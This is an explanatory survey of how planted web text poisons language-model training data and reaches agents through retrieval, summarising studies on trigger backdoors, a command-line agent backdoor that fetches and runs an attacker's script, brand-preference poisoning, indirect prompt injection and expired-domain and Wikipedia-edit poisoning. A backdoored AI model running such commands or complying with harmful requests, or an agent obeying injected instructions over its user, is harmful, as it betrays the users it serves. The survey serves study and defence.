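# How adversarial web content reaches AI models through pretraining data and through live retrieval

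## How web text gets into a model's weights and into its working context

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, take in text from the public web at two points. Developers train them on very large collections of web pages, which sets the models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds to its input. Later, when people use the model, it can search the web or open a page, and the page's text enters the model's context, the working text from which it produces its answer. Anyone who can write on a public page can try to influence a model by either path. Planted text is text that someone puts on a web page for this purpose. It can reach the weights through a crawl (the training route) or the context through a search or page visit (the retrieval route).

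People can plant adversarial content without owning a website, because user-generated content (comments, forum posts, wiki edits) appears on pages that crawlers and search engines already visit. A seller may want chatbots to recommend a product, a propagandist may want them to repeat a false story, and a thief may want an agent with access to someone's email to send a message that person didn't authorize. Some site owners want to keep automated visitors away.

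Suppose someone posts a comment of about forty words in a public forum thread on water filters for hikers. The commenter falsely claims that one brand's filters crack in the cold and that another brand, which the commenter sells, makes the only ones that don't.

### Into the weights

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses mostly web text. Collecting that text usually starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Many training collections begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training collection, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Commercial laboratories publish much less about how they prepare their data,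 so most of what outsiders know about the process comes from open collections like these.

A crawler first has to collect the hiking comment. For that to happen, the forum must accept the comment, the moderators must leave it up, the site must let the crawler in, and the crawler must pick that thread. Many site owners turn crawlers away with robots.txt (a file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages), limits on requests from one address, or legal agreements. The commenter controls none of this, so Graf and colleagues describe such an attacker's influence as "indirect and probabilistic".

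The crawler saves a page's HTML, the code of the page, which has menus and other clutter mixed in. An extraction tool removes the clutter and keeps the main text. If the tool mistakes the comments for clutter, it removes them too, and they don't reach the training data.

Next, rule-based filters discard pages from blocked addresses and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Dolma 3's language filter keeps a page only if a small classifier gives it a probability above 0.65 of being in English and it contains at least two stop words, which are very common words found in almost all English text. A quality classifier then scores the page, and the score needed to pass depends on the page's topic. Deduplication removes repeated copies. Extraction, filtering and deduplication together make up the curation pipeline.

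None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. The filters also score whole pages, so a forty-word comment at the end of a long thread should barely change the score, and it mostly passes or fails with the rest of the thread. Researchers have measured how often comments get through as an inclusion probability, which is the chance that one attempt to plant text ends up in the final training data. Some developers also have a model paraphrase documents, and a planted claim may not survive the paraphrasing.

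During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. One comment changes the weights very slightly, but a thousand comments with the same claim push them in the same direction. Researchers therefore describe the dose as a poison rate, the share of training tokens, or sometimes of documents, that the attacker supplied. After training, the comment isn't stored as a separate entry that anyone could look up and delete.

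Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, this stage includes fine-tuning on examples of appropriate outputs. The developer chooses those examples, and few are likely to concern water filters, so what the model learned about the two brands may persist or fade during this stage.

Data poisoning means putting material into training data to change what a model learns. The hiking comment is meant to have a general effect, making the model slightly more favourable to one brand whenever filters come up. A backdoor is a narrower effect, a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, an ordinary phrase or a kind of situation. For example, a model with a backdoor can answer normally through months of testing but produce gibberish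 when a certain phrase appears. Testers who don't know the phrase have little reason to type it.

### Into the context

When a user asks an assistant which filter to take on a winter trip, the assistant writes one or more search queries. A search engine matches them against its index, the catalogue it has built from earlier crawls, and returns a list of pages, each with a short snippet. Some systems give the model only the snippets, while others open the pages and convert the HTML to plain text, or to a structured form that keeps some of the markup, before the model reads it. HTML can hold text that no human visitor sees, in code comments or in type of near-zero size, and some converters keep it. A site can also send AI agents a different page from the one people get, a trick known as cloaking.

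Text planted on a page that a search engine has indexed may still not affect an agent's report. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches for one question and write a report with sources. They recorded separately whether the planted text reached the agent, whether the report cited the page, and whether the report mentioned what the attacker was promoting. An agent can retrieve a page without using it, or cite the page without mentioning what the attacker was promoting.

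Earlier researchers mostly studied retrieval-augmented generation, a simpler setup in which a model draws on a typically fixed store of documents, and they generally assumed that the attacker could write to that store. On the live web, almost anyone can publish a page, but an attacker can't be sure that a search will return it.

The search results join the developer's instructions and the user's question in one run of text. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, find that this arrangement leaves many applications with no reliable way to separate instructions from data. Indirect prompt injection exploits this basic weakness. Someone places instructions in outside content, and a model that reads the content follows them instead of the user's.

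The hiking comment is an example of retrieval poisoning, the planting of false or promotional claims where a search-using model will find and repeat them. It contains no instructions. Zhang and colleagues also discuss injections under that heading, but the distinction matters in practice because a filter that looks for commands will not flag a confident product tip.

The route ends in an answer or, if the agent can click, fill in forms or send messages, in an action.

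### What the attacker is after

The commenter wants to spread a claim and can do so through either pretraining data or live retrieval. Generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web content so that AI systems retrieve and cite it, is already a trade. It ranges from honest marketing to promoting invented products.

An attacker may instead want to hijack an agent's actions, making it do something its user never asked for, such as passing on private information from its context. Indirect prompt injection suits this aim well because the instruction arrives while the agent has access to its tools and the user's data. A backdoor could in principle do the same, but the attacker would have to guess long in advance what tools the future model would have.

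An attacker may also want to degrade the model's output. Graf and colleagues include in this category both making a model answer certain phrases with nonsense, so that users get nothing useful on a subject, and weakening its refusal to produce harmful material. The counterpart in live retrieval is an instruction on a page that makes a visiting agent produce nonsense. The site's own operator may have put it there to keep bots off.

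### Delay, reach and removal

If an assistant opens the thread directly, the comment can affect an answer minutes after it is posted. Tame The Bots' *Gemini and AI Mode Fetch with Google and Google-Lens User-Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a blogger asked Google's Gemini to open a page at an address with a distinctive parameter, and the request appeared in the site's logs. If the assistant depends on a search index, the comment can't affect an answer until a search crawler revisits the thread. The training route normally takes months, because a crawl, curation, a training run, post-training and a release must all happen first.

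The delay also makes it harder for an attacker to learn what works. An attacker who targets retrieval can question the assistant the same afternoon, see whether the comment worked and reword it. With training data, the attacker has to wait for a new model and even then can't easily tell whether the comment was in the data.

Web text that gets into a model's weights can affect every user, including those who never turn on search, although the effect shows only when a question touches the subject or contains the trigger. Text retrieved into the context affects only users whose questions lead to the page. If a moderator deletes the comment, models can no longer retrieve it, except from stale copies in caches and indexes. Deletion doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on the comment, and Graf and colleagues warn that a repair may require retraining from scratch. Through retrieval,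 though, a comment that stays up can reach every model that browses, including models whose training ended before anyone wrote it.

### Which programs visit the page

AI companies use different programs to fetch web pages for different purposes, and a site owner can name them separately in robots.txt. Training crawlers collect pages to train future models. Search crawlers find pages for a search index. User-triggered fetchers open a page when a user's request calls for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list their programs in their documentation.

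| Company | Training | Search | Visits at a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Google | no separate crawler; the Google-Extended token | Googlebot | Google-Agent and other fetchers |

OpenAI treats the settings for GPTBot, its training crawler, and OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler, as independent. A forum can therefore let its threads appear in ChatGPT's search answers while blocking the training crawler. The hiking comment could then still reach OpenAI's models through search, but not through GPTBot. If the forum admits both crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search. At Anthropic, blocking ClaudeBot signals that the site's future material should be excluded from training, so the block does not cover pages the crawler has already collected.

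Site owners have less control over user-triggered fetchers. Google says its fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user asked for the page. According to Google's *Changelog*, these fetchers have included Google-Agent, which browses and acts for users, since March 2026. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that OpenAI removed earlier wording that said they did apply on 9 December 2025. Anthropic, however, lets site owners block Claude-User.

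Google instead lets site owners control two uses through a single robots.txt name, Google-Extended, which has no crawler of its own. The uses are training Gemini models and grounding, which means basing answers in the Gemini app and Google's Vertex AI service on retrieved pages. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Google-Extended* that this control does not cover the AI answers in Google Search. Those have a separate opt-out that does not affect training, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

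On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a common robots.txt entry that names a use, AI training, instead of a crawler. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will honour the entry from 1 February 2027, Google plans to do so early that year, and OpenAI has promised to do so "in the coming months". Anthropic says it began recognising the entry on the day of the announcement and is extending support across its services. At Google, the entry will also keep a site out of Gemini's grounding.

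These settings record what an owner permits, but they do little against planted text. A forum that wants search traffic lets in search crawlers, which can then collect the hiking comment too, and an attacker with a website will let in every crawler. Blocking one company's crawler also doesn't remove copies that somebody else made. A text from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical documents, calls part of this problem "crawl time vs. inference time". The owner states a preference when the page is crawled, but other parties may use the page later.

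### How researchers study each route

Training experiments directly test what planted text does to a model's weights, but they are expensive because every condition needs a new model. Graf and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each combination of rival companies, text format and poison rate, and their largest model has 1.3 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than a commercial model has. Pipeline measurements cost much less. Researchers take archived pages, replace real comments with test text, run the published filters and count what is left. They don't have to train a model or post anything on a live forum, but their results describe the open pipelines and apply to a commercial laboratory's private pipeline only as far as the two are alike.

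The retrieval route is easier to study. Zhang and colleagues built a framework that alters search results on their way to the agent, so they could test false claims without publishing any on the real web. This works with open-source agents. Commercial assistants fetch pages on their own servers, where outsiders can't alter the results, so researchers audit them by asking questions and examining the answers and sources. These audits capture what real users get, but if an assistant repeats the claim about cracked filters, researchers may not be able to tell from the answer alone whether the claim came from the weights or from a page.

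Researchers can also scan live pages in bulk. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases typical of prompt injections and checked the matches by hand. This method works much better for finding instructions than false claims, because a planted product tip has no telltale wording. Most of their pages came from Common Crawl, which is also the starting point for many training datasets, so a page written to mislead a browsing agent may also be a candidate for pretraining data.

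Researchers test defences on both routes and usually measure both attacks and defences by attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Studies define success differently, and getting the model to name a brand somewhere in a long report is a much less demanding criterion than getting it to send a stranger the contents of an inbox.

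## Training experiments with planted documents

In a training experiment, researchers pretrain one model on ordinary web text and a small amount of planted text, and another on ordinary web text alone, then compare the two.

### Four attacks on open models

Earlier work had mostly poisoned the smaller datasets that developers use in post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to pretrain models on poisoned text and then check whether the effects outlasted post-training. (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, who attacked deep-research agents, are a different team.) They trained models of the open OLMo design at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the open collection that preceded Dolma 3. In most runs, planted documents scattered at random made up 0.1% of the tokens, or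 about 100 million.

Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks. Three were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, repeat its whole prompt (which may hold private information) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over its rival, or believe a false comparison, such as that California is larger than Texas. All the planted documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. An outsider wouldn't know which markers a developer would use to separate the turns of a chat, so the researchers borrowed the formats of five existing models and avoided the one their own chatbots would use.

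Every model then went through clean post-training in two steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate good example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to train the model to make the better one more likely.

Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect afterwards. With the trigger in the prompt, some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, and without it their answers looked the same as a clean model's. Under a hand-written extraction attack, models with more than a billion parameters repeated more of their prompts than clean models did. The false and commercial preferences also persisted on questions worded differently from the planted ones. The attack on refusals failed because safety training removed the harmful compliance, although the trigger still made many answers incoherent. The gibberish attack was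 the strongest, so the team repeated it with smaller amounts of poison and still saw a clear effect when poison made up 0.001% of tokens.

Models of all five sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant about a million planted tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned text or the amount. In practice developers train larger models on more text, so attackers would have to plant more text as models grow only if success depends on the share.

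### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by holding the number of planted documents fixed while the training data grew. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each setting with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

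A planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so gibberish scores very high. The team treated a rise of 50 as visible damage. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

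A second series of runs tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save money, the team resumed pretraining from the halfway point of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published saved states from its training. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of planted examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many were packed into the same batch, the group of texts used for a single update to the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the rule. Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, needed 50 to 90 planted examples to switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

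To see what happens when the poisoning stops, the team waited until the language switch worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but three settings were too few to show a pattern. In another run, five batches made up entirely of planted text, late in a schedule of 143,000 batches, left a backdoor that faded quickly at first and then ever more slowly. With clean training, the model also stopped reacting to strings that merely resembled this backdoor's trigger, so testers would be less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

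Targeted fine-tuning worked much better. German answers represented harmful ones in these experiments, so the team simulated safety training with up to 2,000 German questions answered in English. The backdoor's success rate in Pythia dropped almost to zero, although none of these examples contained the trigger. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%. Souly and colleagues caution that they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the main finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

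### A command-line agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted pretraining text could affect the actions of a command-line agent, a model that turns requests into commands and runs them on the user's computer. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb. The planted behaviour was a single fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, even after the agent is in use.

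All the post-training data was clean. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on roughly 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about using a terminal, and then DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted 200 command-line tasks and a program rewarded correct results.

The team used two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated chat transcripts in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. These transcripts used 32 public chat formats but not the agent's own. Other documents stated the rule in prose as a routine fact about a computer system, in the style of forum answers, manual pages or notes attached to code changes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both kinds, covering 500 topics in each of 20 technical fields so that the rule would appear in many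 settings.

They also compared two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks that ordinary text doesn't contain. After planting the rule in pretraining data, the attacker must therefore put the string where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The attack installs the behaviour through training and triggers it through retrieval. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the company's machines, in which case the user's own request would supply the trigger.

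For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 test requests and ran the agent on each one 32 times. In their main measure, they count a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 tries contains the command, reasoning that an agent in use will meet the trigger many times. They also report how often a single try succeeds. The table gives both measures for the prose rules at a poison rate of 0.1%, after all post-training.

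| Trigger | Measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | at least one of 32 tries | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary string | single try | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | at least one of 32 tries | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | single try | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages over three seeds, and the results vary widely between seeds. The share of requests that produced the command at least once in 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7B model with the ordinary string, and from 3.8% to 20.0% for the 4B model with the rare string. If every rare-string try had an independent 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of requests would have produced it at least once. Only 10.5% did, so a small group of requests must account for most of the successes.

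Differences between the test requests probably explain part of the gap between the two triggers. The ordinary-string requests asked for help setting up systems, sometimes with a remote set-up script, and the planted command suits such requests. For the rare-string test, the team removed tasks that involved downloading or installing anything, so the agent had to add the command to an unrelated job. The team describes no controls that pair set-up requests with another company's path, so it's hard to say how much of the 92.7% depends on the word "anthropic". But paths that appeared in the planted documents worked no better than new ones, which shows that the model had learned a general pattern.

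Imitated transcripts did far worse than prose. In the 4B model they reached 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose gives the model something like a belief, which it can apply in any format, while transcripts teach it a habit of replying that ordinary chat training overwrites. Their measurements can't confirm that this overwriting happened. Most models scored low right after pretraining because they had not yet learned the agent's chat format, and the backdoor became visible only with supervised fine-tuning. The models may instead have learned little from the transcripts in the first place.

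Either way, a developer would have had trouble noticing the poisoning. Poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean ones. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the command on 300 ordinary terminal requests, and the clean models never produced it at all.

The effect nearly disappeared with less poison. The team ran the 4B model with prose rules and the rare string once at each of several poisoning rates. The 32-try figure was 20.0% of requests at a rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005% (about 2,500 documents). At that lowest rate, the single-try figure was 0.07%. The behavior never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably present, but one seed per rate can't show how its strength depends on the dose.

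### Responses that never appear in the data

In all the experiments described so far, the unwanted response appeared somewhere in the training text, so a filter could in principle look for it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn a response that never appears in its training text. They wanted to use this for a benign purpose, to let the owner of a dataset check whether somebody had trained a model on it.

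The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both sequences of random tokens, and keeps both out of the data. Training on this pair would shift a model's weights in a direction set by ∇L, the gradient of the training loss L (the model's error in predicting a text) with respect to the weights. The owner computes this gradient and then searches for other text whose gradient points the same way. The search maximises cos(∇L_secret, ∇L_planted), which is 1 when the two directions coincide. Training on the resulting text shifts the weights roughly as the secret pair would have.

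Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. With less than 0.005% of the training tokens planted, the models ranked the secret tokens among their 20 likeliest continuations so often that the probability of it happening by chance was below 10^-55. However, ranking a token in the top 20 is a weaker result than writing out the response, and the team measured it straight after pretraining. The planter also had to know the model's architecture and tokenizer (the tool that splits text into tokens), which an outsider often wouldn't know for a commercial model. Hu and colleagues' prose rules required no such knowledge, so they are probably the more practical way around a filter.

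### Brand preferences before and after fine-tuning

Like the hiking comment about water filters, the poison that Graf and colleagues used in their training experiments had no trigger. They chose three rivalries (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and planted short questions with answers that favoured one side. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. A single run used only 40 question-and-answer pairs. At the highest poisoning rate, 0.1% of tokens, the 1.3B model must have trained on each pair many thousands of times.

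The researchers tested each model on 20 new sentence pairs for each rivalry. One sentence in each pair favoured the planted brand, and the other was the same sentence with the brand names swapped. They compared the likelihood the model assigned to each, with a score of 50% meaning no preference. Before fine-tuning, the clean 1.3B model scored 52.5% and the poisoned one 71.5%, a difference of 19.0 points. After supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples, the difference was 2.6 points.

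Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The 65M model kept about 40% of its shift, while the 709M and 1.3B models kept less than 15%. The poison rate also stopped mattering after fine-tuning. The 1.3B model shifted by 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. With 20 test pairs per rivalry, differences of about a point may well be noise.

Graf and colleagues also removed the labels that made their planted text look like a chat. This made almost no difference before fine-tuning, when the 1.3B model still shifted by 18.2 points, but after fine-tuning the shift was gone (−0.3 points). Hu and colleagues, in contrast, found that text without a chat format lasted best. But Graf's unlabelled text was still a question followed by an answer, repeated in a few dozen versions, while Hu's documents stated a rule in thousands of settings, so the variety may matter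 more than the format.

### Does the number or the share of planted documents matter?

Souly and colleagues' results directly test whether an attack's success depends on the planted documents' share of the training data. In the 600M model, 100 planted documents made up about 0.0014% of the training data, and the attack failed. In the 13B model, 250 documents made up about a ninth of that share, and the attack worked. A rule based on share can't explain this unless larger models need a much smaller share, which would help an attacker just as much as if share didn't matter.

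Graf and colleagues' figures allow a similar check on preferences without a trigger, although their paper does not present them this way. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of planted text in each run can be calculated. Some pairs of runs had almost the same amount of planted text, but its share of the training data differed tenfold.

| Planted tokens (approx.) | Model | Poison rate | Shift before fine-tuning |
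|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 points |

The shifts follow the amount much more closely than the share. The match is less close for some other pairs, and the shift levels off near 20 points whatever the dose.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, September 2026), a theoretical paper, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It describes the harm from poison entirely in terms of the poison's share of the data, ε. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan pretrained OLMo-style models with different shares of corrupted text and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Over the range they tested, Δ was roughly Cε^a, where a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed with model size and training length.

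The fractional exponent is odd. If the training loss changes smoothly as poison is added, a small poisoned share ε moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. Training on clean data has brought the model to a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small move raises the loss only in proportion to the square of its length. The damage should then grow as ε², and halving the share should cut it to a quarter.

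Halder and colleagues derive fractional exponents from a simpler model that they can solve exactly, a linear regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. The chance that a value exceeds t falls as t^−q, so a small q means many extremes. The method clips every value at a threshold τ. A higher threshold preserves more of the real signal but gives each planted example more influence. When each feature has only a few clean examples, the error is about Kτ^−q + Cετ², where ε is the share of poison and K and C are constants. The first term is the lost signal and the second is the harm from poison. Balancing them gives a best threshold of τ ≈ ε^(−1/(q+2)) and an error that grows as ε^(q/(q+2)). When every feature has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the poison, and the error at the best threshold grows as ε^(2−2/q) instead. For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and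 1, so cutting the share of poison to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

These results are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues because the two groups measure different things. Halder and colleagues measure average quality on clean text and say they do not measure whether a backdoor works. It makes sense that average damage depends on how much clean text surrounds the poison. But a backdoor is triggered by a string that clean documents almost never contain, so more clean documents do little to correct it. The solvable model is loosely similar, since a planted example does the most harm there when few clean examples cover the same feature. Applying that model to real language models also requires assumptions that the paper leaves open.

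So the number of planted examples is the better guide to whether a model learns a given behaviour, but the number needed varies greatly with the behaviour. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs across their three model sizes and got 0% every time. Their documents were about 200 tokens long, while Souly's averaged 1,680, so they would need about 2,100 documents to match the amount of text in Souly's 250. With 2,500 documents, their best result was 1.4%, in the 4B model.

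In runs with 50,000 planted documents and the rare string, the 32-try figure was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. The larger models trained on more text. Neither the number of planted documents, their share of the training text, nor model size explains this pattern. Each result comes from a single seed, and results at 0.1% varied enough between seeds that such differences are unsurprising.

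### Why backdoors grew with model size while preferences faded

Hu and colleagues found that, at a poison rate of 0.1%, larger models were more likely to run the planted command after clean post-training. But Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference. Hu's single-try figures also rise with model size, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that clean post-training does not correct a triggered rule because none of its examples contain the trigger. Fine-tuning changes what a model does in the situations its examples cover. But any question that invites a comparison can bring out a brand preference, so training in balanced, helpful answers would weaken it.

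Several results fit this account. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and so did Hu's prose rules. Other results count against it:

- Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests had a trigger that post-training never showed, and safety training removed the harmful compliance anyway.
- Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor almost vanished after fine-tuning on examples without the trigger.
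- In another of Souly's experiments, the team first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and then continued with harmless instructions only. These contained neither the trigger nor any harmful request, yet after 100,000 of them the backdoor was almost gone.

Leaving the trigger out of the clean training data therefore isn't enough to protect a backdoor. In the first two cases, the clean examples trained the opposite of the planted response (refusing instead of complying, or writing English instead of German), and this training carried over to prompts with the trigger. Hu's clean terminal data may have contained nothing that opposed the planted command. This explanation is better, but it doesn't fit the Llama result well either. The Llama backdoor came from fine-tuning, though, and may have been shallower than one from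 pretraining.

The other half of the explanation, that preferences without a trigger fade, also has a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues' planted preferences lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. At least 50 comparisons shared their 100 million planted tokens, or about 2 million each. Graf's preference faded in a 1.3B model, even though the model received about 52 million tokens on a single comparison, Boeing with Airbus, at the same poison rate. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and different amounts of pretraining per parameter, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Graf's fine-tuning set also probably contained few comparisons of Boeing with Airbus. If so, the preference faded without direct training on it, much as the Llama backdoor did.

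The explanation also leaves open why model size should matter. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who also found that backdoors last better in larger models, though Hubinger's team added the backdoors by fine-tuning. Better retention could explain the rise in Hu's results but not the decline in Graf's, unless the same fine-tuning recipe had a stronger effect on the larger models.

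The distinction between triggers and preferences is also not sharp. A preference for Boeing appears only when someone asks about aircraft makers, so the subject of the question works somewhat like Hu's ordinary string. None of these teams ran the cleanest test, which would plant the same preference with and without a trigger in the same models and give them all the same post-training. For now, the idea that post-training never affects a triggered rule is at best a partial explanation.

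### How far these results carry

Souly's 13B model is the largest in these experiments, but it had no post-training. The largest model that went through full training as an agent had 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues say that the most advanced models are orders of magnitude larger, and they expect the risk at that scale to be at least as severe because attack success was still rising at 4B. Extrapolating from Graf's results in the same way would suggest almost no effect. Both extrapolations are uncertain because they extend a trend to models a hundred or more times larger.

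The planted behaviours were also simple. A model can learn to write gibberish, change language or copy out a fixed command by linking one pattern to another. A more worrying backdoor might make a coding agent add subtle flaws suited to whatever program it's working on. Nobody in these studies tried to plant such a backdoor, and doing so could take far more than 250 documents.

Commercial training has stages that these experiments leave out or shorten. Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues don't know whether the effects of poisoning would persist after it.

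All five teams also added the poisoned text directly to the finished dataset, so they chose the exact dose and no later step could remove or change the text before training. The commenter on the hiking forum can't control how much of their text reaches the dataset or whether it is filtered out first.

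## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical demonstration that an outsider could get material into a real training dataset, using one cheap method for image collections and another for Wikipedia. Both methods require the attacker to know in advance which web addresses a dataset will draw on. Someone who comments on a hiking forum doesn't know whether a dataset will include that page, so Graf and colleagues later estimated the odds that text planted on ordinary web pages would end up in one.

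### Expired domains and timed edits

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. Some of the domain names later expire, and anyone can then buy them. The new owner controls which image later users download under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

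They calculated that in 2023 an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. These two datasets list about 400 million and 750 million images. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, answered every request with an error message and logged the visitors. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images listed on that dataset's six domains and at least half of its requests there were for listed images. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

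The team also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) with one unrelated picture and kept the original captions. A model trained on the altered copy gave the picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. The team also looked for signs that anyone had already used this attack on two of the datasets and found none.

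Planting text in Wikipedia requires a different method because editors undo most vandalism within minutes. Developers usually train on the full copies that Wikipedia makes twice a month, not on the live site, so a false edit has to last only until the copying program reaches the article. The program works through the articles in numerical order at a nearly constant speed, and Wikipedia publishes its starting time. It therefore reaches each article about as long after the start as it did in the previous round. Most of the team's predictions were right to within 30 minutes.

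A malicious Wikipedia edit ends up in the copy only if it is made before the article is copied and editors don't remove it first. Using 18 months of editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the copy if attackers timed them to best balance these two risks. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The team made no edits, so the figures don't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit. They also count only one attempt per article, although an attacker could try again.

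An edit captured in a copy of Wikipedia stays in that copy even if an editor later reverts it on the site. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models trained on Dolma 3, the collection's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023 at the latest. Vandalism in that text could have reached a model more than two years after an editor removed it from the site.

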